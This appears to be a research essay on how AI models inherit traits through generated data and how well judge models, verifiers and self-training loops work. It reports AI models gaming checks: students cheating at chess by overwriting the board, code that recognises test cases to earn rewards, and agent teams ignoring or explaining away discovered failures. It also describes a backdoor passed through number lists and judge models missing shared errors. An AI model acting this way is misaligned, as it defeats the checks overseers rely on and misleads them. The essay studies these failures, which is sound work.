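The random network is the strictest test of a new skill, because its outputs can't have appeared in any pretraining data. The student learned from answers to everyday instructions and lists of words, after the researchers had removed digits and task-related words. It outperformed a linear formula, so it must have learned something about the network's more complicated behaviour. With two other random networks, however, the students did slightly worse than the formula.

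The letter-counting student started with some ability and improved after training on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student made from a different model, Nemotron, gained nothing from the same kind of data, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

The French behaviour is a backdoor triggered by a female name. Unlike the models in the 250-document study, these students learned the trigger and the behaviour from training data that contained neither, only numbers. The backdoor also worked for female names that were not in the teacher's own training data. The three students' success rates ranged from 15% to 39%.

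The chess result comes closest to misalignment. The students played against a chess program they could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. Students trained on number lists from a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58% of games and won 43%. Control students, trained on numbers from ordinary teachers or from teachers with random internal changes, tried to cheat in at most 7%.

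These results show that such transfer is possible, but not that it is common. Except in the letter-counting experiment, the main results came from training on the teacher's probabilities instead of only the text it wrote. With text alone, the student of the random-network teacher learned the answer format but nothing useful about the network. The French backdoor did pass through text alone, but the student first answered in French only after training on about 3.4 million number lists. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

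The main French experiment also used only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, a selection an ordinary developer would have no reason to make. Even with this selection, changing which parts of the model LoRA could adjust kept the rate at or below 1%.

The results also limit Blank and colleagues' explanation. Dubiński and colleagues searched for a single shift in activations that would reproduce the random-network skill. The best one matched the student on ordinary test inputs, explaining 0.39 of the variation. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, it explained only 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the student. Complex traits seem to involve more than one such shift.

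### Inheritance through a judge's scores

A judge model can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented words or decimal numbers. A judge that preferred one animal scored the lists, and the students learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. They then compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

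Of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, animals and type of list, 17 showed a clear shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. On Kim and Choi's measure, a shift of 0.035 changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the 17, the students' actual choice of animal hardly changed. Kim and Choi also report that judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed these tendencies on to students.

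No transfer was detected from judges of another model family. A developer who uses one version of a model to grade the next therefore has a reason to consider a judge from an unrelated family, even if the two judges are equally accurate.

### Would a trait last for several generations?

These experiments stop after one student, so they can't show whether a trait would survive a longer chain. The French backdoor kept about a quarter of its strength. If every later generation also kept a quarter, the rate would fall from 23.5% in the first student to about 6% in the second and 1.5% in the third. But that proportion may change, and a habit such as cheating could grow again if later reinforcement learning rewarded it.

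The students in the same-model experiments also started from a clean copy of the base model, so everything they inherited came through the data. A developer who continues training the faulty version may keep the fault without any subliminal learning. The natural remedy is to return to the clean base model and post-train it again, but this could fail if the developer reuses training data that the faulty version generated.

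## Can models that hallucinate reliably check each other?

Developers increasingly rely on judge models to keep faulty material out of the next model's training data. If the judges caught nearly all of it, the errors and inherited traits in a teacher model's output would matter much less. How reliable the judges are depends on how often they are wrong, and how often they are wrong about the same things as the model they are checking. Critics object that judges hallucinate too, but this alone doesn't show that they are unreliable, since people also make mistakes and still catch each other's.

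### Why models hallucinate

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues treat hallucination as an ordinary statistical error. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A model can learn spelling from patterns because the same rules apply to thousands of words, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. It can get the date right reliably only if the date was in its training data. But pretraining teaches the model to write whatever normally comes next, so after "was born on" it tends to write a date even if it never learned the right one.

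The training data give a rough estimate of how often a model will hallucinate. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species seen only once, about one in five of the next sightings will probably be of a species not yet on the list. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a corpus indicates how much is missing from it.

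The estimate assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability are true. Pretrained models are usually close to calibrated. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier version of the theory, describes the same link between a calibrated model's hallucination rate and the facts missing from its training data. This link can hold even if the training data contains no false statements.

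Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because language models process fragments of words instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Four of the ten used language models as graders, which could sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

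Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability q of being right then expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) points,

which is positive only if q is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure.

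### Is checking easier than producing?

The same paper contains a theorem that seems to favour judge models. It turns a text-producing model into a judge by a simple rule: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong statements. The test consists half of valid statements and half of wrong ones picked at random. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

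error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

δ measures poor calibration and is usually small after pretraining. |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is also small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. When both are small, a model's error rate in judging answers is at most about half its error rate in producing them. Checking is easier in this sense because producing a valid answer implicitly involves ruling out all the invalid ones.

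A model whose error rate is half as high when it judges answers as when it produces them can still be useless as a checker. For example, a model might give each of the 365 dates the same probability of being the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in its training data. When it produces a date, it is wrong 99.7% of the time. When it judges one, the date's probability of 1/365 falls just short of the 1/364 needed for acceptance, so it rejects every date, including the true one. If half the dates it judges are true, its error rate is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

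The test is also easier than real checking because its wrong statements are chosen at random. In a training pipeline, a model generates the false statements, so they tend to be ones to which it assigns a relatively high probability. If the same model judges them using the same probabilities, whatever led it to generate a falsehood also makes it more likely to accept that falsehood. The theorem therefore offers little assurance that a model will catch its own hallucinations. A judge needs something that the generator lacked, such as a search engine, different training or more time to reason.

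### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Two checkers that each miss 10% of false statements both miss 1% of them if their misses are independent, and 10% if their misses coincide. For the cases in between, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that follows from the definition of correlation. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of false statements, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

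both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

If each checker misses 10% of errors (p₁ = p₂ = 0.1), the probability that both miss the same error is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their misses. Dividing by 0.1 gives the share of one checker's misses that the other also misses, 0.1 + 0.9r. The second checker catches the rest, 0.9 × (1 − r).

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
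|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At r = 0.5, a second checker lets through 5.5 times as many false statements as it would if its errors were independent of the first checker's. In a dataset with a million false statements, 55,000 would survive instead of 10,000. The second check is still useful because it removes nearly half of the false statements the first checker missed.

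### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models on one leaderboard answered about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. These percentages aren't values of r, which depends on how often both models are wrong.

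Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and the overrating was worst for models from its own company. It underrated more accurate models. This second bias is a problem for a developer who uses an older model to grade its successor, because the successor gets no credit for right answers that the older model would have got wrong.

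Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in judges that decided whether written answers were correct without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the pattern remained after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

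Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. More capable models still make better checkers if their error rates fall fast enough to offset this. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and the correlation between their misses is r = 0.3, they jointly miss 3.7%. If each misses only 5% but r doubles to 0.6, they jointly miss 3.1%. However, the second checker then catches only 38% of the errors the first one misses, down from 63%.

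Taking the judge from a different company's family of models did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They had 15 open models judge whether simple claims were true. Their main comparison used probes, small classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

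The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two checkers that each miss 10% of errors, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts their joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping r at 0.36 and halving each checker's miss rate cuts them to 2.0%. A developer choosing a judge should usually care more about its accuracy than about who built it. A judge from an unrelated model family may still be worth choosing for other reasons, such as avoiding the preferences that passed only between related judges and students.

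Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around that. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both, they share an error that can be detected without an answer key. For written verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

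### Judges that favour their own family

Choosing the better of two answers is a common way to produce training data, and a judge can be biased in that choice without making a factual mistake. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, with no model judging its own. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how much support the same family's answers received from different judges.

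All four model families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for human raters' preferences didn't reduce this bias. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. Judges gave each word fragment in their own family's text about twice the probability that they gave in other text, and adjusting for this reduced the measured bias by 61%.

The order of the answers mattered more. When Awuni and colleagues swapped it, the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases. Random guessing would have changed it in 50%, so the judges had a systematic bias, and they picked whichever answer came first 78% of the time. A developer can cancel this bias by asking twice, once in each order, and counting a reversal as a tie, but then has no usable verdict on more than half the pairs. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

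Recent findings on self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own answers, are less consistent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of six judges and almost none in Claude Haiku 4.5. It also cites earlier work in which that model strongly favoured its own answers on programming questions and marked them down on medical ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a bias measured on one subject holds for others.

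Even a preference of a few points can matter, because post-training can apply it to millions of comparisons. It doesn't average out as random error would, since every comparison pushes the student towards text familiar to the judge.

### Voting and debate

If one judge is unreliable, a panel might do better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task in which they had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

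effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

However many judges the panel has, its number of effective votes can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6, where r is the correlation between the judges' errors. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the errors had been independent, the panel should have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected from independent errors, and even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human labellers often disagreed too. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes in a different test, in which judges chose the better of two answers.

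Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, collected answers to 330 competition math problems from 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A vote that chooses among the models' answers can't be right on those problems, so its accuracy can't exceed 94.8%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs had predicted that all 67 would fail together only about 2% of the time. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 cases, but the gap suggests that a developer who measures correlation pair by pair will overestimate the reliability of a large panel. When the models were of similar quality, a mixed group did beat repeated answers from a single model.

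How often a model repeats an answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, hard science questions 50 times each. For 77% of the questions, it gave the same answer at least 40 times, but that answer was wrong in 48% of these cases. More consistent answers were more likely to be correct for every model tested, but the relationship was weak.

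In debate, unlike simple voting, models read each other's arguments and can change their answers. Theory doesn't settle whether this should help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts one analysis that gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote with another in which it makes no difference on average. Experiments are also mixed, and *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) notes that results depend on the task, the debate rules and what researchers compare debate with.

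*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of reading other arguments from that of thinking for longer. Three copies of a small open model debated each question for three rounds. In a control, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. For two of the three models tested, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote; the gain for the third was smaller and inconclusive. However, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often with debate than in the control.

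Models were often persuaded before they produced any visible reasoning. Batra and colleagues took models that were about to change their answers and made them answer immediately after reading the others' messages. In debates between copies of Qwen3.5-9B, 65% had already switched to their eventual answer, compared with 22% in the control condition. The explanation that followed often justified a choice already made. Someone reading the transcript would see three models reasoning their way to the same conclusion and might give their agreement far too much weight. Recording each judge's verdict before any discussion avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't remove errors the judges already share.

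### Where a second model helps

The best practical evidence for cross-checking comes from code review. Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of them. All of these bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so the result estimates how many of one checker's misses another catches, as in the last column of the table above. A third is well short of the 90% that an independent checker with a 10% miss rate would catch, but it is a large gain for a check that takes almost no human time.

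The estimate may not apply to Anthropic's current code, because Claude now writes most of it, whereas engineers wrote the code that contained those bugs. A Claude reviewer may be more likely to miss errors made by Claude than errors made by a person. Anthropic also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, which matters because engineers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. A test suite or proof checker has different weaknesses, since it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

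Differences between models can also make imperfect labels useful. Goel and colleagues had small models label training data for larger ones across 15 language tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points on average, ending up more accurate than the small models. They gained most when their mistakes differed from those of the small models. So a model trained on a checker's labels doesn't necessarily learn the checker's errors, as long as it already has some knowledge that the checker lacks.

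Models' shared mistakes may be detectable from their activations. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on activations to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false claim as more suspicious 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to about 65% on kinds of claim it hadn't been trained on. That is accurate enough to help choose which claims a person should check, but not to replace the person.

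### Judging research without an answer key

For many decisions in AI development, a judge cannot look up or test the right answer in time. It may take months to learn whether a research proposal was worth pursuing. Anthropic's comparison of researchers' next steps with Claude's suggestions, described earlier, partly avoided this problem because the Claude judge could see how each session had turned out. A model that helps to choose the next experiment does not have that information.

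Several groups published tests of this kind of judgement in 2026. *rTaste* (2026) covers the early stages of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment research blog in August, tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) shows that a model can fail as a judge by approving almost everything. Given a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, recognised all the research proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A stricter prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it recognised to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound ones to 74.4%. A developer learns very little from a judge's approval without also knowing how often the judge approves unsound proposals.

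### Checking within teams of agents

In the studies above, researchers told a model to check something. When developers split a project among several AI agents, the agents also have to notice that something needs checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents notice this less often in a team than alone.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to compromise. In some runs a single Claude agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

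The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 points for two less capable models. But greater capability doesn't always widen the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

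Records of the sepsis runs suggest why teams did worse than single agents. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer of its failures. When they did discover one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. In a statistical analysis, differences in how often agents tested the program, discovered failures and fixed them accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The same behaviours explained the recommender results less well.

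Srinivasan and colleagues found that no form of review they tried consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent. They tested separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the system's safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any file.

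Training a new model is also easy to divide in this way. One agent might write the data filter, another the grading program and a third the evaluation, and each could do its part well without any of them examining the resulting model. However, the experiments covered only Claude models, and a Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour in the transcripts. Teams that mix models from different developers might check each other more or less than the Claude teams did.

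## When can a model improve by training on its own output?

Models trained on everything their predecessors wrote tend to get worse, but a model can improve if the developer trains it on only the better part of its own output. The model makes many attempts at a set of problems, a verifier accepts some of them, and the developer trains the model on those. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model. Whether this works depends mostly on how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones, though a verifier that misses many errors can still help.

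### How good does the verifier have to be?

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct, and the verifier accepts 540 of them. The share of accepted answers that are correct depends on how many of the 400 wrong answers the verifier also accepts.

| Share of wrong answers passed | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Kept answers that are right |
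|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 540 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| 50% | 540 | 200 | 73% |
| 90% | 540 | 360 | 60% |

At 90%, the verifier has thrown away a tenth of the data and improved nothing. If it passes a share φ of right answers and a share ψ of wrong ones, then

odds that a kept answer is right = odds before selection × φ/ψ.

The model starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, so the odds that an answer is right are 1.5. If the verifier passes 90% of right answers (φ = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.1), the odds rise ninefold to 13.5, meaning 93% of the accepted answers are right. This percentage depends only on the ratio of φ to ψ, so a stricter verifier that passes 9% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones does just as well. It rejects far more right answers, but generating extra attempts often takes little compute.

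Some judge models have a ratio close to 1. In the test of research proposals described earlier, Llama-3.3-70B passed every sound proposal and about 95% of the unsound ones, a ratio of 1.06. If 60% of the proposals had been sound, keeping only those it passed would have raised the sound share to just 61%. With the stricter prompt, the ratio was 1.7 and the sound share would have risen to 72%.

Repeating the loop helps only while the verifier can catch the remaining errors. Suppose the answers are programs and the verifier is a test suite that catches every bug except a crash on empty input, which 40 of the 1,000 programs have. It also wrongly rejects a tenth of the good programs. After one round, 93% of the kept programs are good, and the rest crash on empty input. If each new model writes good and bad programs in the same proportions as its training data, the test suite passes all of the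 bad programs but only 90% of the good ones. The share of good programs falls to 92% after the second round and 84% after the tenth.

### Selection in theory and in experiments

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier must be in an idealised case. A model sorts points into two classes, a verifier selects among its labels, and a student trains on an unlimited supply of the selected labels. If p is the share of labels that are wrong before selection, the right labels outnumber the wrong ones afterwards when

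(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, which is the same as p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The student becomes perfectly accurate if the teacher's error rate is below this threshold, and learns the two classes the wrong way round if it is above. The threshold is 90% for a verifier that passes 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, 64% if it passes half of the wrong ones instead, and 50% if it can't tell right labels from wrong ones. A teacher that is wrong 40% of the time would produce a perfect student even without selection, because most of its labels are right. Wrong labels do much more harm on real tasks, but the threshold still proved a useful score for comparing verifiers.

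The researchers then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, five numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. After 200,000 examples, its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices. But the model often couldn't pick out the accurate answer, since the candidate it gave the highest probability met the 1% standard for only 19% of matrices.

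New models trained on this model's unselected answers did worse than the model itself, even with 10 million examples. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues also tried verifiers that kept every good answer and a random share of the bad ones. The new models overtook the original once the threshold score reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that lets through roughly 54% of bad answers. Only about a third of the selected answers would be good at that level, compared with a fifth before selection, so quite a weak filter was enough.

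Choosing a verifier was harder for news summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of 307,000 articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. When they trained a new model on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones, the new model scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. However, this selection method required human summaries of every article, and the final test also measured shared words.

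Llama-3, a newer model and a more practical selector, was better at summarising but selected summaries little better than chance. Llama-2 did better when it selected from its own summaries using the probability it assigned them, and the resulting student outperformed the original. Feng and colleagues think this method favoured examples that were easy to learn. The student's training data also included many articles that its teacher hadn't trained on, so people still supplied new information through the articles.

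### Where the new information comes from

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is an early version of the loop for language models. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, thousands of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to write the next set of solutions.

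On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, this model scored 72.5%. When fine-tuned to give answers directly, GPT-J scored about 60% and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. In arithmetic, the model at first got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, but after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right.

The new information in STaR comes from the answer key, which people wrote or a program calculated. The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because a problem it never solves adds nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues partly got around this by giving the model the right answer as a hint and asking for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

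Comparing answers with a key doesn't check the reasoning, though. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so nonsensical reasoning that ends in a random choice passes one time in five. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that STaR often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. A developer could therefore raise a model's accuracy and also make it more confident when it hallucinates.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a similar filter but also learns from failures. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is exactly right or its code passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise. Training makes failed attempts less probable, and the model keeps making new attempts, so it learns from its current mistakes.

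In mathematics, the new information again comes from an answer key. In programming, some of it comes from running the code, which can reveal behaviour that neither the model nor the test writer predicted. Each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches one bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a verdict carries 0.08 bits on average. If it never solves the problem, the verdicts carry no information. This is one reason to match the problems to the model's current ability.

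Self-play does this matching automatically. In chess or Go, a program plays against a copy of itself, and the moves that led to wins become more likely. The opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay informative. The program needs no examples of human play, because the rules determine who won. The LessWrong forum post *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI* calls self-play the foundation of recursive self-improvement, since it took programs beyond human level in both games. But few tasks outside games have an exact score that takes almost no computation.

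Researchers have adapted self-play to language models by having them invent their own problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes all the problems, aiming for the edge of what another copy can solve. Such systems work very well where a program can check the answers, as in theorem proving.

Another study in the survey found that self-play lasts only if the developer controls what enters the training set and the reward depends on something real. When either condition failed, the models usually collapsed. An older method, SPIN, trains a model against its own previous version, with human-written examples as the target. In theory, the model converges on those examples, so it can't improve beyond them.

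### What a proof checker makes possible

A proof checker comes closest to a verifier that never passes a wrong answer. A mathematician or a model must first write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in steps basic enough for a computer to check. Writing a proof this way used to take experts years. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI models became good at translating ordinary proofs into formal ones in the summer of 2026, so they can check their own mathematical work.

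On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper. He said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

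The proof was too long for anyone to check by reading, but computers checked it within a day. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the code through two separately written checking programs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports no errors. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community declared its "full confidence" in the proof. Claude's tendency to hallucinate doesn't affect this result, because the checking programs don't rely on a language model's judgement.

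Such a verifier matters most on hard problems, where nearly all attempts fail. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. If a verifier passes 90% of correct proofs and 1% of faulty ones, more than 99% of the proofs it keeps will be faulty. A sound proof checker keeps only correct proofs, so a developer can train the next model on them even if no one understands them.

The Riemann proof took months of work with an expert's guidance, and Alpöge didn't present it as a training experiment, so it is not an example of a model improving by itself. People also still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis this was manageable, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of it. This check takes more work when models produce results in bulk. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*,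 note that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October came with complete Lean proofs, and each of those has its own formal statement to compare with the original problem.

A proof checker also can't detect inherited traits. In the subliminal learning experiments, number lists that passed every format check still gave student models a preference for owls. A correct proof might carry a trait in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this.

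### Tests that models can exploit

Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable verifiers, followed by tests that run a program, judge models, and a model's own confidence. In the papers they reviewed, self-improvement was generally strongest with the most reliable verifiers. They call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, and the papers differ in many other ways.

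An incorrect program can pass a test suite, and reinforcement learning rewards any program that passes. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem properly once in 1,000 attempts, but once in 100 it writes code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Both earn the full reward, so ten out of eleven rewarded attempts are cheats. Training then increases the rate of cheating much faster than the rate of honest solutions. Cheating that hardly affected the original model's scores can become its successor's dominant behaviour.

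Learned graders have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues showing that as training pushes a model towards higher scores from such a grader, the true quality of its output rises and then falls, even though the scores keep improving. A developer who watches only the scores won't know when to stop training.

A reliable verifier doesn't guarantee stable training either. The survey describes experiments by Lin in which a model learned to write code from a verifiable reward. Its success rate climbed and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Two standard methods of keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour didn't prevent the collapse.

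### Tasks with no outside check

An essay or a research plan may have nothing to run and no answer key. A developer can ask the model to criticise and revise its own work, but this often achieves little. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues summarise, models from three companies went through ten rounds of self-criticism on four kinds of task, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over those rounds. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get the models making progress again.

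Using a model's own confidence as the reward can seriously harm the model. The survey cites an analysis by Tan and colleagues, who found that this method rewards confident mistakes too highly, so training strengthens the errors the model is most sure about. This is the worst form of the blind spot in the worked example, because the model and the verifier miss exactly the same errors.

Some methods work without outside answers, which is evidence against the strict claim that a loop needs them. Chen and colleagues describe one in which a model was given only questions. It answered them, judged its own answers and trained on those it accepted, and it improved in mathematics, science and programming. Another method improved a model's code by training it on its own programs without checking them, changing only how they were sampled. The most likely explanation is that these models could already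 solve the problems some of the time, and training made them do so more often. Several researchers suspect that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning with a good verifier.

### Does training add ability?

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

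Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of the two problems on a test in 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If, after training, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, its pass@1 rises to 45% but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

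The original models' success seems to have come from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models could solve. For 24 of the 25 problems that the original model had solved, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The original models also assigned high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that training had made existing reasoning more likely without adding any fundamentally new reasoning.

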